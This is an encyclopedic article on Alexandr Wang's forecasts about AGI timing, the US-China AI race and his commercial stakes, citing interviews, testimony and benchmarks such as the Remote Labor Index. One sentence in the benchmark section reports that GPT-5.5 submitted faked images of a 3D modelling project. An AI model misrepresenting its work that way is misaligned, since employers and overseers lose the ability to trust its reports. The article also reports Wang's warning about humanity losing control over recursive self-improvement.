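# Alexandr Wang's forecasts of AGI and AI progress

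## Who Alexandr Wang is and how he thinks AI advances

Alexandr Wang is an American technology executive who co-founded the data company Scale AI in 2016 and has been Meta's chief AI officer since June 2025. From 2023 to 2025, in interviews, speeches and testimony to Congress, he forecast when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, how the contest between the United States and China would go, and how fast AI would improve and spread. AGI means AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In November 2026 he said that superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, was arriving soon.

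Scale supplied training data to OpenAI, Google, Meta and others, which gave Wang an unusual look at what the leading labs were paying for. He was also selling to those labs and to the Pentagon, so his forecasts need to be read with both his access and his commercial interests in mind.

### From Scale AI to Meta

Wang grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico, where his parents were physicists at the national laboratory that built the atomic bomb. He was studying AI at MIT around 2015, when DeepMind's program AlphaGo was starting to beat strong players of the board game Go. In CSIS's *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang on Securing U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), the transcript of an event at a Washington think tank, he recalled choosing a business by breaking AI down into algorithms, computing power and data. OpenAI and DeepMind were working on algorithms and Nvidia on computing power, but few companies were working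 on data. He dropped out at 19 and founded Scale with Lucy Guo, whom he knew from the question-and-answer site Quora.

Scale's early customers, such as Waymo, Toyota and General Motors, built self-driving cars. Software learns to recognise a stoplight from thousands of pictures in which a person has marked one, and Scale hired contractors around the world to do the marking. In 2019 it worked with OpenAI on GPT-2, an early language model, and then with most of the AI industry. By mid-2023 about 240,000 people were earning money on its labelling platform, according to Semafor's *The 26-year-old CEO who became Washington's AI whisperer* (2023).

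Scale's military work grew out of a trip Wang took to China in 2018. In an article carried by Stars and Stripes (2023), he described visiting a facial recognition start-up where a screen showed the names and personal details of Chinese citizens as they walked into the lobby. Around the same time, Google declined to renew its contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon. Wang concluded that China might overtake the United States in military AI. Scale announced a $249 million Defense Department contract in January 2022, though Semafor could not establish how much of that money Scale received and cited a Forbes estimate of about $60 million from all government contracts by mid-2023. In May 2023 the company put Donovan, a chatbot that summarises intelligence for commanders, on a classified Army network. A later project, Thunderforge, uses AI agents (systems that use tools to carry out multi-step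 tasks) to speed up military planning.

On June 12, 2025, Wang stepped down as Scale's chief executive to lead Meta's new superintelligence division, and Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale for a minority stake, as reported in TIME's *Former Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang on AI's Potential and Its 'Deficiencies'*. Wang kept a seat on Scale's board. Meta was trying to recover from Llama 4, which Goldman (2025) described as a flop in *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble*. The deal hurt Scale's business. Google and OpenAI were reportedly ending their contracts with the company, and within weeks it laid off 200 employees, about 14% of its staff. Fortune (2025) quoted its interim chief on the need to "win back customers".

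### The three pillars

Wang still breaks AI progress down as he did when he was a student. In ChinaTalk's *Scale's Alex Wang on the US-China AI Race*, an interview from about June 2024, he described it as three exponential curves stacked on top of one another. Computing power grows because chips improve and developers use more of them. Data has grown steadily since ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures that set off the deep learning boom of the early 2010s. Algorithms improve through research. He usually calls these the three pillars. His favourite example is the progression from the first GPT to GPT-3, which he called "very boring from a research perspective". OpenAI kept essentially the same algorithm but used more data and computing power, and the models became much smarter.

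His account of data depends on the distinction between pre-training and post-training. In pre-training, developers use tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to train a large neural network on roughly all the text on the internet, so that it learns the patterns in that text. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is hard to use. Post-training makes it useful. People write good answers for the model to imitate, or rate its answers so that it learns to give the kind they prefer. Wang argued in mid-2024 that most recent progress had come from post-training. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 in autumn 2022, and in his view nobody had since pre-trained a model that massively outperformed it, yet further post-training had made the older GPT-3.5 better than GPT-4 was at its release.

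Wang acknowledged that researchers disagreed about how far post-training can go. Some thought it only draws out abilities the model already gained in pre-training. Others thought that post-training GPT-4 might cover much of the distance to AGI, and Wang judged that events had so far favoured this second view.

Pre-training, meanwhile, was approaching what the industry calls the data wall. Developers have now used almost all the text on the internet, which took people decades to write, and new text accumulates slowly. Although labs can buy more chips, they have no comparable supply of new text to train on.

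The existing text also leaves out much of the thinking behind people's work. Wang gave the example of a financial analyst. A developer who wants a model to do the analyst's job can get the spreadsheets, but the analyst's thoughts while building them (which figures looked wrong, which assumption to drop) went largely unrecorded, so a model has nothing to learn them from. Wang made the same point about agents in *Unlocking AI's Future* (George and Wang, 2024), a conversation hosted by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The best models at the time failed at ordinary tasks like looking something up, writing a short program and then drawing a chart. People do this all the time, but the internet has no collection of records of them doing it.

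Wang calls the missing material "frontier data": experts' worked reasoning, complex code and mathematics, and step-by-step records of agents completing tasks. Producing it costs far more than marking stoplights. Semafor found Scale advertising for specialists at around $40 an hour in 2023, when a labeller in Venezuela might make $1. Wang saw other ways around the wall but did not expect them to remove the need for experts. Developers can train models in simulated environments, but skilled people have to build those. Models can also generate synthetic data, which Wang described as a one-time gain. A developer might triple its data that way, but after that the new text mostly repeats the old.

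Wang told ChinaTalk that "you need all the pillars to come up together," and he expected that to take somewhat longer than the industry assumed. If data is the slowest pillar, doubling the chips helps less than it used to, and progress depends on how fast experts can supply data. For that reason he gave lower odds to AGI by 2027 than his friend Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had just published a long essay on the subject. He compared AGI to the self-driving car, which enthusiasts had promised in two years but which took ten.

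When Wang talks about AGI, the weakest of the three pillars limits overall progress, but when he talks about China, strength in one pillar can make up for weakness in another. He does not seem to have addressed this tension. At CSIS in May 2025, he pointed out that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba had far less computing power than American labs but had still produced models on a par with theirs. He concluded that the race was "a three-variable equation". A country short of chips would stay behind on the first view, but on the second it could make up the shortfall with better data and algorithms. Both views could be partly right if one pillar can compensate for a small gap in another but not a large one. Wang never quantified this trade-off, so the three pillars are more useful for explaining a result afterwards than for predicting it.

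### What he stood to gain

Wang did put figures on how to divide the money. They appeared in a letter to President Trump, which he publicised on January 21, 2025 with a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post: "Dear President Trump, America must win the AI war." In the letter, which Scale AI published in full, he wrote that leading technology companies spend about 60% of their AI investment on computing power, 30% on data and 10% on algorithms, while the US government spent roughly 90% on algorithms. He asked for five things:

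- more government spending on AI, divided more as industry divides it
- a task force to review the regulations that affect the AI workforce
- federal agencies whose data is ready for AI by 2027
- an energy plan within the first 100 days
- regulation sector by sector, with federal standards for testing AI models

Wang closed by offering Scale as a partner. The company had a direct interest in three of the five requests because it sold data, prepared government data for use in AI, and tested models. The other two, on energy and workforce rules, were outside its business. The following month, the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale as its first outside model evaluator.

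Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* opens with the advertisement and argues that AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China because it serves them. Lucy Suchman, a retired Lancaster University professor who studies military uses of AI, had objected more broadly in the 2023 Stars and Stripes article that each side in an arms race uses the other's arming to justify its own, which keeps the race going. Albergotti (2025) defended Wang in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*. He acknowledged that some critics saw the proposals as "self-interested hype" but called that view a huge mistake, given what the US could lose by dismissing AI. This doesn't really answer the charge, because a company that sells data could overrate its importance even if AI matters enormously.

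A public version of the argument took place in Doha on February 23, 2025, the day Scale signed a five-year agreement with the government of Qatar. Felix Salmon of Axios asked the audience at a technology conference whether America must win the AI war. Fewer than six people agreed, according to Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025). Salmon then asked what America was fighting for, an exchange that TRT World's *America's AI war* (2025) recounts from a hostile angle. Wang predicted in reply that nearly every country would end up building its AI on either American or Chinese technology. The prediction suited his interests as an American supplier speaking in front of a new foreign customer, but it could still be right.

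Wang answers the charge by saying that defence work was the harder way to make money. He told ChinaTalk that it would be far easier to grow the company outside national security, and told Stars and Stripes that Scale did not need military money to succeed. At CSIS he recalled sceptical investors and employees who quit over the decision, and called supporting the military a "moral imperative". This is fairly persuasive for the early years, but less so once Scale had a substantial defence business and had spent over $1 million lobbying the federal government in 2022.

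Some of his forecasts suited Scale. He predicted that producing expert data would be the hardest part of making AI transformative. When TIME asked him whether automation threatened the data-labelling trade, he predicted that more and more people would move into it. His warnings that China was ahead on data also suited Scale. In April 2025 he urged Congress to create a "national AI data reserve", The Japan Times reported. *Scale AI's Alexandr Wang says US is trailing China on data* (Combs, 2025) reports that on June 4, eight days before he left for Meta, he said the US had to match China's data programmes.

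Other statements did not help Scale's business. In September 2024 Wang told Andreessen Horowitz that "basically, no agent really works" and that fewer corporate trials of AI had reached everyday use than the industry expected, while Scale was selling AI applications to corporations. In January 2025 he told Albergotti that a country's AI strength would depend directly on its computing power, which Scale did not sell. His caution about AGI by 2027 is harder to classify. It was an unexciting message from a company that had just raised $1 billion on the AI boom, but his reasons included a shortage of the kind of data Scale produced.

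Wang's incentives changed at Meta, where he runs a lab whose stated purpose is to build superintelligence. In November 2026, Levent Alpoge of Anthropic announced that he had used the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Wang then wrote that humanity could hardly expect to keep control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors. Giella (2026), in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, compared this warning with an August essay by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who had complained that AI developers' talk was "filled with doom". The warning went against his employer's message, but it was not free of company interest. Wang went on to praise Meta's safety work and cite Zuckerberg's call for every lab to spend most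 of its computing power on serving customers, a rule that would probably constrain Meta less than some rivals because of its vast consumer business.

### Which statements can be scored

A forecaster's interest in the outcome is a reason for caution until the outcome is known. After that, people can judge the forecast by its accuracy, provided it had a date, a definition and an observable result. Wang's prediction that AGI was two to four years away meets this standard reasonably well. It has a time window, and he supplied a test, which is whether a system can use a computer as a highly capable remote worker would, though people can still disagree about what counts as "highly capable".

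Many of his other statements sound like predictions and are something else, or lack one of the three parts.

| Statement | What it is | How to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses will adopt AI fairly quickly but "way slower than most people expect" (ChinaTalk, about June 2024) | Forecast with no date or measure | By rough direction only |
| More people will move into AI data work (TIME, April 2025) | Forecast with no date | By whether the number of workers rises |
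| On its current path the US risks falling behind China (Scale AI, January 2025) | Conditional warning | Only if the US stayed on that path |
| China has said it will dominate AI by 2030 (Semafor, June 2023) | Report of another party's goal | By whether China said so |

Wang's claims about the present need separate treatment from his forecasts because they were true or false when he made them, regardless of what happened later. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2025, Wang (2025) stated that China led on data, the United States led on computing power and the two were level on algorithms. Fortune (2025) also reported his claim that DeepSeek had obtained more advanced Nvidia chips than it admitted to.

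Conditional warnings are the hardest to test. If Washington had stayed ahead, Wang could have said that it listened, if it had done everything in the January letter, or that he had only spoken of a risk, if it had ignored him. Odds without numbers are also hard to test. Wang put a "lower probability" on AGI by 2027 than Aschenbrenner did, which could mean 5% or 40%.

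## His forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Wang has given one dated forecast of AGI. On January 23, 2025, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said it was two to four years away, or between January 2027 and January 2029. Eight months earlier he had described a much slower path, and in November 2026 he wrote that superintelligence was arriving. As of December 2026 the window has not opened, so it is too early to judge the forecast, but there is good evidence on how close AI has come to the test he set.

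### Slow progress in 2024

Wang gave his fullest account of the slow path in the No Priors podcast episode *The Data Foundry for AI with Alexandr Wang from Scale*, released on May 22, 2024. The hosts asked what he believed about AI that other people did not. He said reaching AGI would be more like curing cancer than developing a vaccine. Cancer is many diseases, and researchers who solve one still have most of the work to do on the next. Wang similarly expected developers to build each of AI's abilities separately, with its own supply of data, and one day to look back and realise they had built AGI. He spoke of a time frame of about a decade, although the published captions drop words at that point and he may have said "decades".

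His main reason was that abilities did not carry over well from one area to another. As he understood the research, training a model on large amounts of video did little to improve how it handled text, and vice versa. He told No Priors that long tasks were a second obstacle. People can pursue a goal for years and adjust as they go, while models learn from short samples of human work. He compared a model to a shot glass full of human intelligence. He thought better designs would help a lot, but he called the problem "a somewhat fundamental limitation". When a host asked at what point human experts would have nothing left to add to the models, he said never. He found the overall picture reassuring because slow and steady progress would give society time to adapt.

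The ChinaTalk interview followed within weeks. It is undated, but Wang treated Apple's June 2024 announcement of its AI features as recent news. He thought AGI by 2027 was less likely than Leopold Aschenbrenner did, but he said it was "in the realm of possibility" and that people therefore had to take it very seriously.

The comparison with self-driving cars came from Scale's history. Around 2014 many people promised full self-driving within two years. They repeated the promise every year until the public stopped believing them and the market crashed. The companies that survived kept working, and by 2024, ten years after the first promises, Waymo was running driverless cars in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix.

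The analogy gives good reason to expect some delay, but it is a poor guide to the length. When Wang spoke, 2027 was about three years away, and a fivefold delay like the one in self-driving would put AGI near 2039. He thought AGI would take "a little bit longer" than people were saying, but not dramatically longer. In the same interview he suggested a much faster route. If further training could get GPT-4 to solve graduate-level mathematics, he said, the model probably had the underlying intelligence to do almost anything a person can. That is hard to reconcile with what he had just told No Priors, that success in one area would help very little in another.

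### Two to four years

Wang made his Davos forecast while discussing revenue from language models with the television channel CNBC. He said this revenue could grow to a trillion dollars, and that he expected this to take fewer years rather than more. In GoTranscript's text of the interview, he adds that "we're sort of in the two to four range", and the next sentence is "Two to four to get to AGI."

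The transcript seems to run the two speakers together here, and the second sentence may be the host checking what Wang meant. If so, "two to four" could originally have referred to the revenue. But Wang did not correct the host and went straight on to define AGI. In its report of the interview, reproduced in Newsio's *Scale AI CEO says China has quickly caught the U.S.*, CNBC also took him to be forecasting AGI. It is fair to hold him to the forecast, but it was a passing remark, not the result of a worked-out model.

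He defined AGI more carefully, as a system that can use a computer and all the tools on it the way a person does, and "basically be a remote worker in the most capable way".

This does not strictly contradict what he said in 2024, because AGI could arrive in 2028, which would fit both his doubts about 2027 and the new window. But his expectations had clearly changed. If he thought AGI was equally likely to arrive at any point in the two-year window, he was putting half the odds on 2027, the year he had doubted. A forecast centred on January 2028 is also much sooner than a decade of slow progress would suggest.

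Wang does not appear to have explained the change, but the most natural inference is that he was responding to advances in AI. Between the two interviews OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek soon produced a rival to it. In October 2024 Anthropic released a tool that let its Claude models read a screen, click buttons, type and move between programs. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told CNBC that the tool could carry out tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Wang had expressed doubts about AI's progress in reasoning and long tasks, the areas where these advances came, and the Anthropic tool closely resembles what he described in his definition at Davos.

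He may also have been forecasting something narrower, since a system can do a remote worker's job without every ability that listeners to No Priors might have imagined when he talked about AGI. His incentives had also changed a little. He was in Davos two days after his advertisement urging America to win the "AI war", and a short timeline made that message more urgent.

He was still critical of the models. In the same CNBC interview he introduced Humanity's Last Exam, Scale's new set of very hard expert questions, and said that no model scored above 10% on it. Three months later he told TIME that AI models seemed really smart from a distance but that anyone who used them for the key parts of a job would find them "quite deficient". He added that people would always find areas where the models needed to improve. This does not fit easily with his forecast that AI would be able to work as the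 most capable kind of remote worker by early 2029, unless he thought AGI would still have many gaps.

Some other industry leaders made bolder claims than Wang. At Davos in January 2026, a year after Wang's forecast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, Fortune (2026) reported. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that the world was already slipping past AGI towards superintelligence. Wang's range is easier to score than Altman's statement, which included no test. Fortune contrasted Amodei and Altman with more sceptical figures, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

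### Whether AI can do a remote worker's job

How close AI has come to meeting Wang's definition depends on how much weight one gives to "in the most capable way". If AGI only has to operate a computer as people do, Anthropic had arguably built it three months before Wang made his forecast, so he must have meant something harder.

A more demanding reading is that AI can produce a skilled worker's output when a person directs it, and the evidence for this is strong. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about using AI, judged in *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026) that the best models of September could reliably do weeks' worth of human work with proper guidance. He had one of them reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library in 3D without a floor plan, using a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. It placed about 5,000 identifiable books among 27,000 shelf slots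 and marked each one as certain, a guess or unknown.

Two months later, in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he considered whether Anthropic's newest model was AGI, which he defined as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He answered "almost". His definition is close to Wang's test, but Mollick pointed out that it left out most actual jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many.

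A remote worker also has to finish projects without close supervision. While at Scale, Wang helped create a direct test of this as a senior author of *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which Scale produced with the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. The researchers collected 240 freelance projects in 23 categories, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some had taken more than 100 hours.

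For each project, an AI agent receives the written brief and input files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare its files with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best agent achieved 2.5%.

By July 2026 the best score was 16.1%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. Better models were only part of the reason scores had risen. The Center for AI Safety had also added a second agent that played a demanding client, opening the files, checking them against the brief and sending the work back for correction. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others.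 It completed only 218 of the 240 projects before US export controls interrupted the test, but counting the other 22 as failures would still give it 14.6%.

That is more than a sixfold rise in under nine months. At that rate of growth, agents would complete about half the projects by around the end of 2026. This projection is unreliable because it uses very few data points, the testing method changed along the way, and the remaining projects may be harder. Still, the July result of 16% is a poor basis for ruling out success by January 2029, especially as Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2.

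The index is harder than Wang's definition because its 240 projects span dozens of professions. No human freelancer could do them all, so an agent could fail most of them and still match a good remote worker in one field. The index is also easier in one way, because Mazeika and colleagues left out work that needed conversation with a client or took time to show results, both of which are ordinary parts of a remote job. Employers also need to be able to trust a remote worker's account of what they have done, which a completion rate does not measure. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its work, and an evaluator could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

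ORGWorld, a newer benchmark, comes closer to the daily routine of a job. It puts agents through simulated nine-hour workdays in which their responsibilities change and they have to follow an organisation's rules without constant direction. EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the days and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models completed less than 20%. An employee who failed three workdays in ten would not be considered highly capable, but the leading models are now much nearer to that standard than the rest.

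The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 of its own tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could not yet automate its work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff judged the models by the standards they apply to one another, and the top models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Anson Ho, an Epoch researcher, had earlier tried to automate his own job. AI failed every task he set, but he forecast that this would change by the end of the decade, about a year after Wang's window closes.

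Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with newer models. None of the six models, including the two that top Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard for an Epoch employee. They tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for a first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. These faults matter a great deal at a research organisation but might matter less in a remote job with more routine work, so Epoch's result is better evidence against the strictest reading of Wang's definition than against a moderate one.

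Another way to track progress is by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes about half the time. Length works reasonably well as a measure of difficulty in programming, but it did not predict which Remote Labor Index projects the agents would fail. A model that can handle a long coding task might still fail a short design task. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities useful for AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

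On a moderate reading, Wang's forecast is close to coming true slightly early, because a person with good judgement can already direct AI to do a large share of a skilled remote worker's tasks. On a strict reading, an employer should be able to give the system a job and leave it unsupervised, which was not yet possible by December 2026. The strict reading seems closer to what he said, because a remote worker who needs a supervisor to catch basic errors of judgement is not working "in the most capable way".

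### "Superintelligence is arriving"

Wang went further in a post on November 22, 2026, after Levent Alpoge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. He wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that AI models were "clearly going to be intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". He described the proof as the work of "an alien mind that we don't understand" and called building an atomic bomb a homework problem by comparison (Lichtenberg, 2026, *'Superintelligence is arriving'*). He also pointed to two years of advances in coding, hacking and AI agents, according to *Meta AI chief Alexander Wang warns humanity must rethink control* (The New Indian Express, 2026).

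In the post, Wang gave no date for superintelligence and did not say that AGI had arrived. He wrote that humanity's actions "over the next year" would have great consequences, but that is a deadline for people to act, and superintelligence could come well after it. But if superintelligence is close, AGI must be at least as close, so the post strongly implies that he still expected his Davos forecast to come true.

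He wrote that the remaining obstacles were "no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". By plumbing he presumably meant connecting models to the data, software and equipment they need.

Much of this list would have fitted into his 2024 interviews. He had told No Priors that developers would have to collect expert knowledge one area at a time, and the field-specific know-how on this list is very close to that. In 2024 he saw the missing knowledge as a reason to expect slow progress for a long time, but in 2026 he treated it as the last gap, because he believed the models were now intelligent enough to close it.

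AI's record in mathematics supports him on intelligence. In 2024 he thought that a model capable of graduate-level mathematics could probably do almost anything, and AI has now gone far beyond that level. But Epoch's November results, published only five days before his post, show that brilliance in mathematics guarantees little about ordinary work. Wang's position that the models have the intelligence but lack the know-how can explain both facts, but not how long the know-how will take. His own analogy with self-driving cars suggests that it could take longer than expected, since the cars could already drive in demonstrations when enthusiasts made their two-year promises, and most of the ten years went into making them dependable.

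AI research may be easier to automate than remote work in general. Much of it consists of programming and running experiments, where a computer can often check the result, and Kinniment and colleagues had reported rapid improvement in these abilities two days earlier. If AI does automate research on itself, it could also shorten the remaining work in other fields. That would be the strongest reason to expect the last stretch to go faster than it did for cars, though experiments still take time and chips.

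The post drew more than 8 million views in its first half day, by a count Lichtenberg cites, and alarmed people across American politics. Jon Favreau, Barack Obama's former chief speechwriter, called the situation madness and said elected officials should do everything they could to stop the labs. The conservative commentator Megyn Kelly asked how many more such warnings an adequate response would take. The journalist Jemele Hill compared the moment to a disaster film in which a scientist warns of a meteor and everyone keeps writing grocery lists. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence, Giella reported.

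Wang had already criticised the belief in the industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to build it safely, calling it "lazy thinking". After the backlash he replied to Favreau, "What I am saying is this path is not inevitable." He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model by several months as an example of a company choosing to slow down.

His reply makes the November 2026 statement conditional. He was describing where the present path leads and urging people to leave it, whereas at Davos in January 2025 he had forecast when AGI would come without attaching conditions. If governments or companies slowed AI development enough to push AGI past January 2029, the two-to-four-year forecast would be wrong, but the warning could still have been right.

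## His forecasts about China catching up

In the Davos interview where he gave his AGI forecast, Wang also said that a Chinese lab had caught up with the best American ones. Six weeks earlier he had said the United States was ahead. His statements about China are easier to check than his AGI forecast because most of them described the situation at the time. He was right that China could follow very quickly, but he overstated how completely it had caught up.

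### A fast follower

On July 18, 2023, Wang told a House subcommittee that the US had "clearly raced ahead" in language models, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). He predicted that China would probably "squash" much of the technology because it was impossible to censor. ChatGPT could say all sorts of things, and Beijing had just ruled that AI must adhere to socialist values.

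This forecast failed because Chinese developers censored their models and kept building them. *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*, a Stanford analysis by Mok, describes DeepSeek's chatbot refusing to answer questions about Chinese politics, and cites a security firm that found the censorship crude and easy to detect. Wang himself had given the subcommittee evidence against the forecast when he testified that China had launched more than 79 large language models since 2020.

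By December 2023 he had dropped the idea. In a written statement for a Senate forum on national security, Wang (2023) said China had 130 language models, about 40% of the world's total. He wrote that the US was leading but China was "a fast follower" and was investing heavily to catch up. He thought China was already ahead in computer vision, and cited a 2022 contest in spotting objects in aerial images, where Chinese companies and universities took four of the top five places.

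People have also credited Wang with predicting that China would lead the world in AI by 2030, a date that comes from the Chinese government's AI plan. IT Brew's *Scale AI CTO on China’s role in the AI race* came close to doing so in May 2024, when its interviewer said Wang had acknowledged that China was "predicted to be an AI world leader by 2030". Under the government's plan, which Creemers, Webster and colleagues (2017) translated in *Full Translation*, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025 and become "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. Wang himself said "They want to be the leader by 2030" in Briefly's *Scale AI CEO Alexandr Wang issues stark warning*.

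### From "carbon copies" to a close race

In mid-2024 Wang was confident in American research. He told ChinaTalk that the best Chinese models were "basically carbon copies of American models", which made US leadership the default. But he was very worried about security at American labs, and said that as it stood, there was "no way that the United States will win".

The two statements are consistent if American labs invent things and China then steals them. A finished model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. Wang pointed to the recent arrest of a Google engineer who, Wang said, had pasted secret code into Apple Notes, exported it as a PDF and walked out the door.

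The main allegation against DeepSeek turned out to be distillation, which means using a strong model's answers to train another model. The Washington Times (2025) reported that by April 2025 the House Science Committee was reviewing OpenAI's claim that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's models to train its own. A developer can distill a model as an ordinary customer, so locking down the weights would not prevent it. Wang was right to worry about American advances leaking to China, but better lab security would have stopped only one kind of leak.

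Another assumption he made in 2024 held up poorly. He told ChinaTalk that the US should expect China to be "behind us meaningfully on scaling law", meaning that each doubling of computing power would improve Chinese models less than American ones. Within seven months, DeepSeek was famous for getting more out of its chips than American labs did.

In *Scale AI’s Alexandr Wang’s Predictions for AI In 2025* (Kantrowitz, 2024), an interview published on December 12, 2024, Wang said the US was still ahead overall. He credited export controls with holding China back and said that investment in Chinese start-ups had collapsed after a government crackdown. But he also pointed out that DeepSeek was the first lab anywhere to replicate OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and he said Chinese labs were "extremely good at catching up".

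His scores for the three pillars show how his assessment moved:

| Date | Algorithms | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | US ahead | US ahead | Open contest on military data, which the US could win decisively |
| December 2024 | US ahead | US ahead | Open contest |
| April 2025 | Level | US ahead | China ahead |

Wang reasonably changed his view on algorithms in response to DeepSeek's V3 model, released around Christmas 2024, and its reasoning model R1, released on January 20, 2025. His change of view on data is harder to explain, because he cited Chinese government programmes but no comparable test.

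Xi Jinping was less confident about China's algorithms than Wang was. On April 25, 2025, about two weeks after Wang told Congress that China and the United States were level on algorithms, Xi told the Communist Party's leadership that China was short of "basic theory and key core technologies", according to Chhabra's Senate testimony (2025). Xi was urging officials to work harder, so he had a reason to stress the gap.

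### What Humanity's Last Exam could show

At Davos on January 23, 2025, Wang said that DeepSeek's model was "the top performing or roughly on par with the best American models". His evidence was Humanity's Last Exam, which Scale and the Center for AI Safety released that day.

The organisers had asked academics around the world for the hardest questions they could write, in subjects from mathematics to classics. Each question needed a short, checkable answer. They tested every question on leading AI models and discarded those the models could answer. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts reached expert reviewers, who cut them to around 3,000. Nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the final set.

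In the first published results, DeepSeek-R1 scored 9.4% and o1 scored 9.1%. R1 could not read images, so it was tested only on the text questions. On 3,000 questions, a score of about 9% has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way, so a lead of 0.3 points is too small to show that R1 was better. The result supported the description "roughly on par" but not "top performing".

The organisers' choice of questions also favoured R1. They kept only questions that several American models, including versions of o1, had failed to answer correctly. R1 had not been released at the time, so they did not remove questions that R1 could answer but those models could not. An exam made up of short academic questions is also a poor measure of how well a model writes software or carries out long tasks. Wang made a similar point in the interview, telling CNBC that models were good at different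 things, which made it "hard to put a clear stack ranking" on them.

Other tests did support him. A CNBC report transcribed in GoTranscript's *China's AI Leap* (2025) found that V3 was more accurate than OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a range of mathematics and coding tests, and that R1 beat o1 on some. Mok judged R1 as good as o1 at a tenth of the price, although o1 Pro, a more expensive version of o1, still gave better answers. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* called V3 and R1 arguably two of the best models in the world.

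Industry leaders disagreed. In early 2024, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had put China two to three years behind. Now he said on ABC that it had caught up in six months "in a way that is remarkable". Ruth Porat, president of Google's parent company Alphabet, said in Davos the same week that the US was "probably a year-plus ahead in models", according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Challenges Silicon Valley’s Assumptions About AI Costs* (2025), though she did not think its lead was guaranteed.

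Porat's estimate looks too long for publicly available models. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, and R1 matched it four months later. But Wang was comparing R1 with the best model on sale, and OpenAI had already shown much stronger results from o3, o1's successor, in December, so R1 was still behind.

Wang repeated the claim at CSIS on May 1, 2025, when he called DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen "certainly on par" with the American frontier. The claim was harder to defend by then because OpenAI had released o3 two weeks earlier.

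### The 50,000 chips

In Davos, Wang said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, powerful Nvidia chips that US rules barred from sale to China, and could not talk about them. He did not say where the number came from. If DeepSeek had instead matched OpenAI with far fewer chips, export controls might be pointless.

DeepSeek's own figures were much lower. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had 10,000 older A100 chips, bought before the controls, and had trained V3 on H800s, a slower version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with the first US rules. DeepSeek's technical paper reported that the V3 training run used 2,048 H800s for a total of 2.788 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, this came to $5.576 million, the figure that shocked investors. As the paper acknowledged, that figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, so DeepSeek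 could have owned many more chips.

Saleem reported in *NVIDIA Says DeepSeek's Breakthrough Is "Fully" Compliant With US Export Restrictions* that Nvidia sided with DeepSeek and called its work "fully" compliant with export rules. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, since evidence of smuggling would strengthen the case for tighter controls on its sales.

The most useful estimate came a week later from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It also estimated about 50,000 chips, but across the whole Hopper family, which includes the H100, the H800 and the still weaker H20. It thought around 10,000 were H100s. Mok cites reports of 50,000 H800s. Wang or his source may well have heard "50,000 Hoppers" and repeated it as 50,000 H100s.

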